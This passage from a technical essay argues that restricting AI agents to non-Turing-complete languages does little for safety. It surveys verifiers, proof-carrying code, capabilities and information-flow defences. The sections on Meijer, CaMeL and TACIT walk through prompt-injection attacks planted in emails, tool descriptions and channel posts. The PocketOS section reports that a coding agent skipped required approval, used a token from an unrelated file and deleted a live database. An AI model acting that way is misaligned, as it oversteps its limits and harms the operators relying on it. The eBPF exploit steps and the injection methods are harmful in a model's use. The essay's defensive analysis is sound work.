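Adding more rules to a gatekeeper doesn't avoid this result. For any system that never certifies an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that the system can't certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. Since a reliable system can't certify such a program, the search never succeeds and the program never performs the action. The program is only slightly longer than the gatekeeper's certificate checker. He built one for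 each of four simple checkers, and none performed the forbidden action in 100,000 steps.

### What a time limit changes

If programs can run for at most T steps, a checker can decide whether a program will break a rule by running it for T steps in a sandbox. For the rule about requests, the checker also needs a limit on the number of requests.

Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can always be right about whether a program performs a forbidden action within time T and also take much less time than T on every program. Given any checker, he writes a program that runs the checker on the program's own code. The program then performs the forbidden action if the checker reports that it is safe, and does nothing if the checker reports that it is unsafe. The checker can avoid a mistake only by taking so long that the time runs out before the program can act. The program is short even when T is enormous,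 because it contains little more than the checker and the number T.

The proof doesn't rule out checkers that are fast on most programs, or checkers that sometimes decline to answer.

Restricting programs to LOOP doesn't prevent this trick. A program can contain its own text without any unbounded loops, so the trick works against any checker that can be written in LOOP, which includes nearly every practical checker by the theorem that Kladov explains. A language too weak to run the checker does prevent the trick, and this is a point in favour of very restricted languages such as Cedar. Preventing the trick doesn't help with `handle`, which never runs a checker.

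Finite memory has much the same effect as a time limit, because a checker can run a program until it stops or repeats an earlier state. But Pérez-Acle proves that, for programs with m bits of memory, an always-correct checker must take time on the order of 2^m on some of them and needs roughly as much memory as they do. In practice, according to Melo and colleagues, each computer needs a bigger one to check it, and the bigger one is itself still unchecked.

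### Random programs and hostile ones

Theorems about all programs don't show how often ordinary ones cause trouble, so Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine, with 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6 percent ever performed the forbidden action.

A test that ran each program for eight steps caught every unsafe program of length 4 but missed 30.2 percent of the unsafe ones of length 24. With 16 steps it missed 2.9 percent of the longest programs, and with 32 steps 0.2 percent. With 64 steps it missed two programs in total, and with 128 or more it missed none. Most unsafe programs showed unsafe behaviour within about six steps.

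These figures are encouraging, but we can learn little from them about AI agents. An agent doesn't choose its instructions at random, and a program that deletes old records on the first of the month would pass a test run on any other day. Pérez-Acle himself warns that the simulations don't estimate how deployed agents behave.

Programs designed to fool the checker gave the opposite result. He took eight checkers and wrote a program against each one, using time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran programs for the full time was right every time. The other seven were wrong at every limit about the programs written against them. Two ran programs for part of the time, and one searched the code for the forbidden instruction. The other four always answered yes, always answered no, guessed at random or judged by length. The programs written to fool the checkers were only a few hundred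 characters long.

The test for secrecy made one kind of error that longer runs didn't remove. It ran each program with both secrets and compared the outputs when time ran out. With a limit of 64 steps or more, it wrongly rejected between 0.03 and 0.37 percent of the compliant programs, depending on their length. In every case examined, the program published the same endless series of values for both secrets but at different speeds, so one run had always published more values than the other when the test stopped. The test made no mistakes on the roughly 305,000 compliant programs that finished both runs in time. A total language would therefore have prevented this error, provided that the test waited for both runs to finish.

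Pérez-Acle also gave his checkers a program that searches the even numbers above two for one that isn't the sum of two primes and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. Mathematicians have conjectured since the eighteenth century that no such number exists. A test of a million steps covered every even number up to about two million and found nothing wrong. A total language would exclude this program because it needs an unbounded loop, but it would still admit a function that does the same check on a single even number given as input. That function always stops, but whether it is safe on every input depends on the same conjecture.

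### A weaker language is not a finite model

Pérez-Acle offers three questions for deciding whether his theorems apply to a system. The first is whether the agent submits code in a Turing-complete language with no fixed limit on running time. "If not, the system is a finite model", he writes, and exact classification is possible, though perhaps not feasible.

That would be a strong argument for the ban if it were true, but `handle` is a counterexample. It can be written in a language that has no loops and so is not Turing-complete. It still accepts whole numbers of any size, so it has infinitely many possible inputs, and no finite model covers them all.

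An appendix to the same paper gives another example of this, a program that takes an input n and returns 1 if a given machine halts within n steps and 0 otherwise. The program always stops, but it returns 0 on every input exactly when the machine never halts. No checker can therefore decide, for all programs of this kind, whether they return 0 on every input. Pérez-Acle concludes that guaranteed termination doesn't make rules about infinitely many inputs decidable, which contradicts his first question.

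His three rules don't expose the mistake, because all three can be checked in a total language. He judges the forbidden action by a single run, on input 0, and secrecy by two runs, one for each secret, so a checker can wait for those runs to finish. The third rule, that every request gets an answer, holds automatically. But some languages that satisfy the ban don't allow all three checks. In the earlier language that adds a HANG instruction to LOOP, no checker can always decide whether a program answers every request.

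The first question would be sound if it were about whether the whole system has a fixed, finite number of possible states. Limits on memory and input size ensure this in any language, including Python.

### Accepting only some safe programs

A gatekeeper has to admit the programs its operators need and reject all forbidden ones, but it may admit or reject any other safe program. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that always reaches a decision can do this exactly when some decidable set contains all the needed programs and no forbidden ones. For instance, if operators only need programs that load a number and return it, the gatekeeper can recognise those from their text.

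A simple list can exclude many safe programs, however. Pérez-Acle examined every possible program of a very small kind, with three to five internal states, using a list that admitted only those without the forbidden action. The list admitted no unsafe programs, but it admitted only 71.9 percent of the safe programs with three states and 47.3 percent of those with five. The equivalent list for secrecy, which allowed no publishing, admitted 35.3 percent of the safe programs with three states and 10.9 percent of those with five.

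A similar list for functions like `handle` would reject any function that contains a call to `delete_database`. This keeps out the versions with 42 and 114, but also the harmless one with 113. A more sophisticated checker could use remainders on division by 9 to accept the version with 113. Its developers could keep adding facts about equations, and each would let in more harmless functions. But any checker that never accepts a dangerous function will fail to accept infinitely many harmless ones.

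## Checking each program instead of restricting the language

A system can also accept programs in an expressive language and run only those that pass a check. No checker can approve every safe program and reject every unsafe one, but a conservative checker is useful if it approves enough of the safe ones. For more than a decade, Linux has checked eBPF programs this way before running them in the kernel.

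### The Linux eBPF verifier

The kernel is the core of an operating system and has full control of the machine. Through a system called eBPF, Linux lets users add small programs to the kernel, often to filter network traffic or monitor the machine. Programmers usually write them in C or Rust, and a compiler turns them into bytecode, which consists of simple low-level instructions. A mistake inside the kernel can crash the machine, so a part of the kernel called the verifier checks the bytecode before it runs.

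The verifier steps through the program without any real data. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*, it records whether each register (a slot that holds one value) contains a number or a pointer (a memory address), the smallest and largest values a number could have, and any binary digits that are certain. For example, if a program reads one byte, the value lies between 0 and 255. After multiplication by 14, it is at most 3,570, and its last binary digit must be 0 because 14 is even. When the program tests whether a number is greater than 8, the verifier follows both branches, with a minimum of 9 on one and a maximum of 8 on the other.

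The verifier uses these records to check every memory access. For example, if a program reads bytes 12 and 13 of a network packet, the verifier rejects it unless the program first tests that the packet has at least 14 bytes, because with a shorter packet it would read memory outside the packet.

A program with 30 independent `if` statements has about a billion paths. To avoid following them all, the verifier stores the situations it has already approved at each instruction. If it has found the rest of the program safe for any value from 0 to 255, it doesn't need to check it again for values from 0 to 10. It also rejects a program if it examines a million instructions, counting repeats, without finishing. *Did you know?* (2023), an explanation of these limits, adds that programs from users without special privileges may contain at most 4,096 instructions.

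The verifier originally rejected all loops, and the opening lines of its documentation still describe that rule. A kernel patch, *bpf* (Starovoitov, 2019), made it simulate loops one repetition at a time before the program starts. If exactly the same situation comes up twice, the verifier reports an infinite loop. Starovoitov noted that this test may miss some infinite loops, which then hit the million-instruction limit. A harmless two-instruction loop that counts to a million also hits the limit, because simulating it takes two million instructions.

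A more sophisticated analysis could cover all of a loop's repetitions at once. *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier* (Zingerman, 2026) describes one that works out how each register changes per repetition. For a loop that counts from 0 to 1,000, it checks the body once for all the values from 0 to 999 together, and needs two visits instead of a thousand. It more than halved the number of instructions examined for 89 of 382 complex programs. But 38 of the 6,705 programs in the whole test collection went from accepted to rejected. One difficulty is that the loop seems able to end at any repetition once the counter stands for all its values at once. If another register changes in a way the analysis can't describe, the verifier may have to follow a thousand different exits.

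### Safe programs that the verifier rejects

*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives a simple example of a safe program that fails the check. The program writes two records, one after the other, into 800 bytes of space. The first record takes up u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800. The second starts at byte u and may use the remaining 800 − u bytes, so it always ends by byte 800.

The verifier stores a separate range for each number. It records that the second write starts between bytes 0 and 800 and is 0 to 800 bytes long, so it calculates that the write could reach byte 1,600. It rejects the program because it has no record that a later start means a shorter length.

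Rejections like this create a lot of work for programmers. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, found 72 changes to popular eBPF projects that existed only to get safe programs past the verifier. In 27 of them, programmers split a program into smaller ones to stay within the verifier's limits. In another 22, they changed the source code to make the compiler produce different bytecode. The developers of one research project, which stores frequently requested data in the kernel, had to split two programs into seven.

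Even the compiler's settings can affect whether the verifier accepts a program. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) shows a correct program of two short functions, one of which only adds 1 to a number. The verifier rejects it when the compiler's optimisations are off, and reports an invalid memory access that the source code doesn't contain.

Jia and colleagues propose replacing the verifier with the safe part of Rust, a Turing-complete language whose compiler prevents most memory errors. Their system, Rex, uses a timer to stop programs that run too long. Programmers no longer have to deal with verifier errors, but users have to trust the Rust compiler. Like eBPF in practice, Rex aims to contain trusted users' mistakes, which is easier than containing attackers.

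### Flaws in the verifier

The verifier can also accept unsafe programs. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw from 2022 that involved pointers that may be null, meaning that they have the value 0 and point to nothing. A program could copy such a pointer, add 1 to the copy, and only then test whether the original was null. On the branch where the original was null, the verifier recorded both pointers as 0, although the copy was really 1. An attacker could multiply the copy by any number to get an offset that the verifier still recorded as 0, then use that offset to read or change memory elsewhere in the kernel. The developers had forbidden arithmetic on several types of possibly null pointer but had left out a newer type.

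Chen and colleagues classified a sample of 642 eBPF vulnerabilities by where they occurred. The sample included 114 in the verifier, 54 in the compiler that turns approved bytecode into machine code, and 420 in the runtime, which includes the kernel functions that approved programs call. A loop-free language would do little to prevent most of the runtime vulnerabilities, because its programs would call the same functions.

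Some harmful programs pass because they break no rule that the verifier checks. *Heimdall* (2026) tested a system that uses an AI model to translate eBPF programs into Rust, and reports finding nine bugs in real programs the verifier had accepted. The worst leaked about four kilobytes of kernel memory with each filename the program reported. The verifier had checked that the copied bytes would fit in their destination, but could not determine where the filename ended.

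### PRSafe

In *PRSafe* (2020), Mahadevan, Takano and Miyaji tried to make programs easier for the eBPF verifier to check by basing a language on primitive recursive functions. They blame Turing completeness for infinite loops and unlimited memory use. PRSafe has `for` loops with a start and an end, and a function may call itself only with a smaller argument. They wanted the compiler to give programmers clearer error messages and then produce bytecode that the verifier would accept.

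Primitive recursion would guarantee that a kernel program stops, but that is only one of the things the verifier checks. Jia and colleagues list five other goals for kernel programs, which concern access to memory, types of data, the release of locks and other resources, undefined operations such as division by zero, and the size of the stack. PRSafe avoids many memory errors because its only data types are whole numbers and true-or-false values. But a language without pointers or arrays can't inspect a packet, which was the original purpose of these kernel programs. If PRSafe's designers added packet access, they would need bounds checks like the verifier's.

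PRSafe's rules allow a loop that counts from one to a trillion, the kind of loop the verifier's limit is meant to keep out of the kernel. The paper's own factorial function shows that termination alone doesn't make a program correct, because it handles n = 1 and n > 1 but stops on n = 0 without returning a number.

PRSafe was also only a prototype. Mahadevan and colleagues had not finished the check that recursive calls use smaller arguments, and they published no tests on real eBPF programs. The eBPF verifier is frustrating to work with, but it checks the properties the kernel needs.

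### Proof-carrying code

Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, used this difference to divide the work between a program's author and the kernel. The kernel publishes a safety policy. The author sends a program with a proof that it obeys the policy, and the kernel checks the proof before running the program. The kernel doesn't have to trust the author or the software that found the proof.

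Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters written by hand in machine-level code for a DEC Alpha processor, which is about as unrestricted as a language can be. Their software took about 5 to 10 seconds to produce a proof when it didn't need human help, and the kernel checked the proof in one to three milliseconds. The filters then ran without further checks and were faster than filters in the original Berkeley Packet Filter language, eBPF's predecessor.

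Sun (2025), in *bpf*, a set of proposed patches, adds proofs to the eBPF verifier. When the verifier can't show that an operation is safe, it writes down a formula for the bad case and sends it to a program outside the kernel. For the program with two records, the formula says that u is between 0 and 800 and that the second write goes past byte 800. The outside program has to prove that this is impossible:

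1. The write starts at u and has a length of at most 800 − u.
2. It therefore ends at u + (800 − u) = 800 at the latest.
3. It goes past byte 800 only if 800 > 800, which is false.

The real certificate has 33 steps because it also covers conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. With this method, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had rejected before. The software that searches for proofs can have more than 500,000 lines of code, but the kernel only has to rely on a checker of about 5,000 lines.

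However, those 5,000 lines contained serious mistakes. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the checker. One of its rules for comparing products holds for ordinary whole numbers but can fail for numbers stored in a fixed number of bits. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, 64 × 2 wraps round to −128, which is less than 0 × 2, although 64 is not less than 0. Since anything follows from a false statement, Cai and colleagues could build a 13-step certificate that the checker accepted as proof that any operation was safe. Another bug made the checker accept some steps without checking them. In tests on real programs, these made up 7.2 percent of all steps.

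Their replacement, Keel, comes with a proof in Lean that it accepts a certificate only if the bad case is impossible. It also stops if checking exceeds a time or memory budget based on the certificate's size. In their tests, Keel was slightly faster than the faulty checker and accepted everything that the faulty one had correctly accepted. Users still have to trust the compiler that translates Keel and the part of the verifier that writes the formula.

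Certificates can also make loops quick to check. Fink (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF*, describes a prototype in which the certificate contains an invariant, a fact that stays true however often the loop repeats. For a loop that reads a packet, the invariant might be that the pointer never passes the packet's end. The checker confirms that the invariant holds at the start, that one repetition preserves it, and that it makes every read safe. This takes no longer for a million repetitions than for ten. A separate measure that decreases with each repetition can show that the loop ends.

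### Meijer's proposal for agents

In *Guardians of the Agents* (2025), the computer scientist Erik Meijer proposes requiring AI agents to prove that their plans are safe before carrying them out. His main example is an agent that can fetch and send emails. A user asks it to summarize her inbox, and one of the emails contains an instruction to send the summary to an outside address without telling her. An agent that chooses its next action after reading the emails may follow that instruction.

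In Meijer's design, the model writes the whole plan before it sees any email. For this request, the plan has three steps:

```
emails  = fetch_mail()
summary = summarize_emails(emails)
return summary
```

The model that later writes the summary still reads the malicious email, but it can't add a step to the plan. The worst it can do is write a bad summary. In Meijer's example, the model lists the email as suspicious.

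The plan itself could be malicious if somebody has tampered with a tool's description. They might add an instruction to the description of `fetch_mail` to always send a copy of the emails elsewhere, and the model might include that step in the plan. To catch this, an administrator writes a rule that data from `fetch_mail` must never reach the body of an email to an address outside the company. An ordinary program-analysis tool then searches the plan for a path that would break this rule. If it finds one, the system doesn't run the plan.

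Meijer restricts the plan language heavily. Plans are JSON files that may call only tools from a fixed list. Each step names its tool, arguments, result and next step. The plan refers to emails by a name such as `emails`, so their text never becomes part of the program. He doesn't rely on banning loops, and mentions that a proof might need loop invariants. The user's protection comes from completing the plan before any untrusted text arrives.

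This makes some useful requests difficult. If a user writes "Do whatever my manager's latest email asks", the model can't plan the steps without reading the email. It could write a second plan afterwards, but the email would influence that plan, and the user would have to rely on the rules to block anything harmful. Meijer acknowledges that nobody had formally measured how planning ahead affects agents' performance, though he expects it to help. He would keep some checks at run time for facts that a tool can't establish in advance.

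### Cedar

Cutler and colleagues designed Cedar, the policy language that Amazon uses to check agents' tool calls, so that a tool could answer questions about every possible request, such as whether a new version of a policy allows anything the old one forbade. They left out features that would make such questions impossible to answer. Cedar translates each question into a formula for a solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true.

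Suppose an administrator's rule allows a discount if the customer is Platinum and orders at least 50 units. Somebody rewrites it to allow the discount unless the customer is not Platinum *and* the order is below 50 units. The two rules sound alike, but the solver can look for a request that the second allows and the first forbids, such as a Platinum customer ordering one unit. If the solver had found that no such request exists, the new rule would be at least as strict as the old one for every customer and order.

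Nested loops over whole numbers of any size would make such questions undecidable, as they do for LOOP programs. Cedar has no loop that applies a test to every item of a set, and its whole numbers are fixed at 64 bits. It also leaves out regular expressions and allows only simple wildcards in text. Its designers made these choices so that every policy question would translate into a formula that a solver can in principle settle, which is a stricter requirement than a ban on Turing completeness.

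The example of Cedar therefore supports restricting a language, but for a more specific reason than the one given for the ban. Amazon's system checks each tool call when the agent makes it, so the company can analyse its few rules thoroughly without analysing the many programs the agent writes.

### How often models write verified code

Proofs used to take so much work that few programmers wrote them, but AI models have reduced that work. Bursuc and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with machine-checked proofs. The models succeeded on 82 percent of tasks in Dafny, a language whose checker fills in many proof steps automatically. They succeeded on 44 percent in Verus, a similar tool for Rust, and 27 percent in Lean, where the programmer usually has to supply more of the proof. The tasks differed between languages, so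 these figures aren't a fair comparison of the languages. The best result on an easier task, completing proofs for existing Dafny programs, rose from 68 to 96 percent in about a year.

Keel shows how far this had come by November 2026. The proof that its C code matches its specification is 52,398 lines long, and the proof of its time and memory limits is another 12,863. Cai and colleagues chose the design and the theorems and developed the proofs with Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. They didn't have to trust either model, because Lean checks every proof. When they later added 13 rules to the checker, the new code and proofs took only 633 lines.

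A language without unbounded loops saves programmers from having to prove that each program stops, but this is a weaker reason for a ban if the model that writes a program can also easily write the proof. Checking memory safety or the flow of private data requires an analysis or a proof in any language, with or without such loops. A strict checker is also less of a nuisance when a model writes the program than when a person does, because the model can revise the program when its proof fails.

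Restricted languages still have an advantage for short, routine programs. An agent that loops over five sales regions gains nothing by proving that its program terminates if the language already guarantees it. A success rate of 82 percent would also leave almost one task in five without an approved program, so operators would need to decide what the agent should do in those cases.

### Proving the wrong thing

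A proof only shows that a program meets its specification. Meijer gives the example of a request to delete two files, foo.txt and bar.txt. The model writes a plan that deletes `*.txt`, every text file. This plan is provably correct if the specification says only that foo.txt and bar.txt must be gone afterwards.

Meijer's remedy is a frame condition, which states what must stay the same. He adds one to the `delete_file` tool's specification, requiring that all files that don't match the tool's pattern stay unchanged. This isn't enough, because every text file matches `*.txt`. A plan that deletes them all still satisfies the tool's specification and removes the two requested files. The plan needs its own frame condition, that every file except foo.txt and bar.txt must remain. With both conditions, a checker would reject `*.txt` and accept a plan that deletes the two files by name.

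A condition like this is easy to miss, even in an example about two files. In Fink's eBPF project, the authors describe the safety policy as a central design problem because it has to cover every kernel function a program may call and keep up with changes to the kernel. The filename leak that *Heimdall* found is the same kind of failure, since the verifier enforced its rules about memory but had no rule about where a name ends.

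Models can help draft specifications, but a model that writes both the specification and the program may make the same mistake in both. It could also choose a specification that is easy to satisfy. For an agent's plans, it would be safer for people to write and carefully review a few rules that apply to every plan, like Meijer's rule about outside addresses. Such rules can prevent particular harms without specifying everything the user wants.

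### What a trusted checker cannot certify

Even with a perfect specification, some safe programs will fail the check. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, apply the old diagonal argument to AI systems that verify programs. They define three properties:

- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
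- People *trust* it if they assume that it is accurate.
- It has *human-level reasoning* if it can solve every case for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can have all three. In the simplest version, the system is a function `check` that always finishes and gives the same answer each time. Somebody then writes this program:

```python
def godel():
    if check(godel) == "always stops":
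        while True:
            pass
```

The answer "always stops" would make itself false, as with `contrary` in the proof about the halting problem. An accurate system therefore never gives that answer, so the program stops. People who trust the system can follow this short proof, but the system can't certify the program.

Attaching the human proof as a certificate, as in proof-carrying code, does not fix this, because the proof assumes that `check` is accurate. If the checker accepted that assumption and approved the program, the program would loop forever, and the assumption would be false.

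The result also covers harmful actions, much like Pérez-Acle's theorem about safe programs that a gatekeeper can't certify. Here too, a ban on Turing completeness helps only if the language is too weak to run the checker.

Panigrahy and Sharan's definition of human-level reasoning is very demanding, since a single contrived program can make a system fail it. They stress that their result is about the worst case and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. A gatekeeper for agents doesn't need human-level reasoning in this sense. It can refuse `godel` without depriving anyone of anything useful, because the program, when it works as the proof predicts, only runs the checker and stops.

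## What programs are permitted to do

A language can comply with a ban on Turing completeness and still be very dangerous. For example, a language could have only one instruction, DELETE, which deletes a company's database. Every program in it would be a finite list of DELETEs, so it would always stop. The language couldn't even add two numbers, so it would be far from Turing-complete.

WebAssembly, the low-level format that many languages compile to, is Turing-complete because its current version lets a program create linked records without any fixed limit, and a chain of records can serve as a Turing machine's endless tape. But WebAssembly has no instructions for opening files or contacting servers. A compiled program, or module, can do these things only by calling imports, which are functions that the system running it supplies. A module with no imports can compute anything computable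 but can't delete a database.

Such a module can affect the outside world only through its answer and the resources it uses. Operators can limit its time and memory with a meter. They also have to be careful with the answer, because if the surrounding system runs it as a command, the module effectively has all of that system's permissions.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses (Live Science, *'I violated every principle I was given'*). The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the agent was doing a routine task and deleted the database to try to fix a credentials problem. The agent had found an access token, which works like a password, in an unrelated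 file (Ticong, 2026, *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*). It had instructions to get approval before any destructive command, but it didn't ask. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, and the company later got its data back.

Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the blog of the cloud provider Railway, shows the command. It is a single web request with this content:

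```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

The request specifies one operation and one storage volume, and contains no loops. An agent could send it from any action language with access to Railway's service, even one that allows only a single tool call at a time, so a ban on Turing completeness would not have prevented it.

Narrower permissions would have prevented an AI coding agent from deleting a startup's live database. The agent's access token worked across environments, so an error in the company's test system could reach its live one, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The backups were on the same volume as the data, so one call removed both. Railway, the hosting provider, already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website, but deletions requested by programs took effect at once. Tom's Hardware's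 *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to those requests, so an agent can still send one, but somebody has time to reverse it.

### Capabilities and sandboxes

The simplest way to limit a program's permissions is to give it none. Pure languages do this by only letting programs calculate results from their inputs, however powerful those calculations are. But an agent eventually has to do things such as send an email or update a record, so some of its programs need permissions.

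Programs usually get their permissions from the account that runs them. Any function in a Python program can open any file that the user can open, simply by giving its name. The computer scientists Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn proposed an alternative in 1966, called capabilities. A capability is a value that a program can't forge and that gives access to one particular thing. These two functions show the difference:

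```python
def save_by_name(path, text):
    open(path, "w").write(text)

def save_to(file, text):
    file.write(text)
```

The first function relies on a general permission to open files, while the second can write only to the file it receives. In a capability language, every function has to work like `save_to`. An agent that summarises contracts might receive one capability for reading the contracts and another for writing a single summary file. If its program looped forever, it could keep writing to the summary file but not to any other.

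This works only if programs can't create capabilities out of ordinary data, for example by guessing a memory address, and if no library gives them access without a capability. Python doesn't meet these conditions, because its programs can inspect and change their own internals. The PocketOS token is an example of what happens without them, because it was ordinary text that any program able to read the file could use.

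A sandbox limits a program from outside by running it in a restricted environment where, for example, it can open only certain folders and contact only certain servers. Operators can use one with any language. However, a sandbox doesn't follow what happens between the operations it allows. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, give the example of an agent that may read a private file and contact a cloud-hosted model. The sandbox lets the agent send the file's contents to the model because both operations are permitted. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, make the same point about a sandbox that allows email.

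### Effect types

A program that needs a capability it doesn't have may fail halfway through. With effect types, a compiler can detect the missing capability before the program starts, because each function's type lists the outside effects the function may have. Odersky and colleagues use effect types in TACIT, a system in which agents write their actions in the programming language Scala 3. In their notation, a function of type `String -> String` turns one text into another and does nothing else. A function of type `String ->{f} String` may also use the capability `f`, which might be a file.

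TACIT protects secret data by putting it in a wrapper called `Classified`. A program can apply a function to the contents only if the function is pure:

```scala
secret.map(text => text.toUpperCase)            // accepted
secret.map(text => { f.write(text); text })     // rejected
```

The compiler rejects the second line because the function in that line uses `f`. The first line's result is still wrapped. If the agent prints it, the user sees the text but the agent sees only asterisks. To summarise a secret document, the agent can pass it to a separate, trusted model, whose answer is wrapped too.

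Types can also ensure that a permission expires. Suppose a program gets access to a folder for the length of one block of code. If the block returned a function that reads the folder later, the access would outlast the block. But the function's type would have to mention the folder's capability, which does not exist outside the block, so the compiler rejects the program. *LACUNA* (2026) uses the same feature of Scala for programs with gaps that a model fills in. The model's code can use only the capabilities that have names at that point in the program.

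Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT with two models, in 131 trials each. Most trials used malicious instructions hidden in project files, and a few used direct requests for secrets. With the wrapper, no secrets appeared in the agents' output. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. Writing typed programs did little harm to the agents' performance. On a customer-service benchmark, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary tool calls, and on a coding benchmark one model scored 1.6 points lower.

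Scala is Turing-complete, and TACIT's agents may use recursion freely. The protection comes entirely from the types and the library of permitted operations. An agent could still reveal something about a secret by how long a calculation takes, and the types don't cover other programs the agent starts, such as the version-control tool git.

### Safescript's literal host names

Safescript's parser accepts `host: "api.example.com"` but rejects a request whose host is a variable, so a tool can list the hosts a program could contact by reading its source code.

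The rule works without the ban on loops, because a loop that sends a million requests runs the same line with the same server name in it every time. It does require that programs can't build new code from text and run it, or reach the network except through the function that sends requests. That function must also refuse redirects to servers that aren't on the list.

Loops would make it harder, though still possible, for Safescript's tool to trace which data goes to each server. Here is a program in a Python-like language:

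```python
x, y = "hello", "hello"
while more_work():
    send("api.example.com", x)
    x = y
    y = read_secret("api-key")
```

The loop sends "hello" twice and the secret key on its third repetition. A tool can find this out without running the program by going through the loop's body repeatedly and marking every variable that might contain the key. The first pass marks `y`, the second marks `x`, and the third finds that a marked value reaches the server. A fourth pass finds nothing new, so the tool stops. The tool never removes a mark, and a program has finitely many variables and named secrets, so the analysis always ends, even if the program doesn't.

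Safescript's ban on loops matters more for its estimates of memory and running time. The tool adds up the amounts declared for every operation in the program, and an unbounded loop would have no finite total.

A list of hosts also doesn't show what requests a program sends to them. Safescript requires a literal for the host but not for the rest of the request, so a program with permission to contact Railway could send a request to delete a volume. Safescript would still have hindered the PocketOS agent because it has no operations for reading files, so an agent with no other action language couldn't have found the token in a file.

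### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, defends agents against malicious instructions in the data they read. Like Meijer's later design, it has a model write the whole plan before anything untrusted arrives. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give this example of a plan:

```python
messages = read_channel_messages("general")
email = query_ai_assistant(
    f"Extract Bob's email from: {messages}", EmailAddress)
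send_direct_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

A second model, which has no tools, reads the channel and returns an address. An attacker who posts in the channel can't add a step to the plan, but they can post their own address as Bob's, and the plan will then send the message to them.

To prevent this, CaMeL tracks information flow. Its interpreter labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their labels, so `email` carries the label of the channel messages. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels of the arguments. A policy that allows messages only to addresses from trusted sources would block the last line, even if the address were really Bob's.

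AgentDojo, a benchmark for such attacks, covers four kinds of office and personal tasks. Odersky and colleagues set CaMeL's published results beside their own for TACIT, with 963 attacks on each of two models. One attack succeeded against each system. TACIT's failure was mild, since the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a planted review that recommended another. With OpenAI's o4-mini model, the systems completed these shares of the users' tasks:

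| Tasks | CaMeL | TACIT |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Slack | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 74.3% | 68.6% |

With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL completed only 1.4 percent of the travel tasks, against 64.3 percent for TACIT.

Estimates of how much CaMeL's protection reduces agents' usefulness vary. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which applies CaMeL to groups of agents, calls the reduction comparatively modest and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning. In a test without any attacks, Nikolaou and colleagues found that CaMeL completed 49 of 97 tasks with a small Claude model. Many of the failures were bad plans, but CaMeL also blocked at least 17 legitimate tasks. Better planning would help with the first problem, while the blocking depends more on how strict the policies are.

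CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python that has no arbitrary `while` loops and doesn't let plans define functions. These restrictions guarantee that a plan ends as long as each tool and model call does. The protection against attackers comes from the fixed plan, the labels and the policies. If DeepMind added unbounded loops to the language, the interpreter could still label every value and check every call.

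### Leaks and a proof

Information flow is easy to track incorrectly. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes two gaps in CaMeL. The first involves a variable that the program changes only if some secret condition is true. CaMeL adds the secret's label only when the variable changes, but an unchanged variable also reveals something about the secret. The second gap is in the ordinary Python loop that reruns CaMeL's interpreter after a failed attempt. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question, and enough attempts can reveal the whole secret.

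CaMeL's restrictions on loops and functions don't close either gap, because the variable needs only an `if` statement and the retry loop is outside the restricted language.

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small Turing-complete language for agents in which every value has a label and recursion is unlimited. They proved in Lean that its programs satisfy noninterference, which roughly means that if two runs start with the same public data but different secrets, each public result is equally likely in both. The proof covers every program in the language, including those a model writes while the agent is running. This is a far stronger guarantee about secrets than any ban on Turing completeness offers.

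An agent built in LLMbda resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's policies turned off. Turning those policies on halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed.

The theorem doesn't cover what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes, and this one exception does involve computing power. In a Turing-complete language, a program can loop forever if a secret bit is 1 and stop if it is 0. A total language prevents this particular leak.

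Loops that always end can reveal much more, though. Tallam and Miller describe a loop that requests a web page a secret number of times. If the number is 4,821, the web server will log 4,821 requests. LOOP would allow a loop like this, so a system that protects secrets has to treat each request as depending on the secret number. Tallam and Miller suggest capping the number of repetitions or combining the requests into one.

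### Quasar

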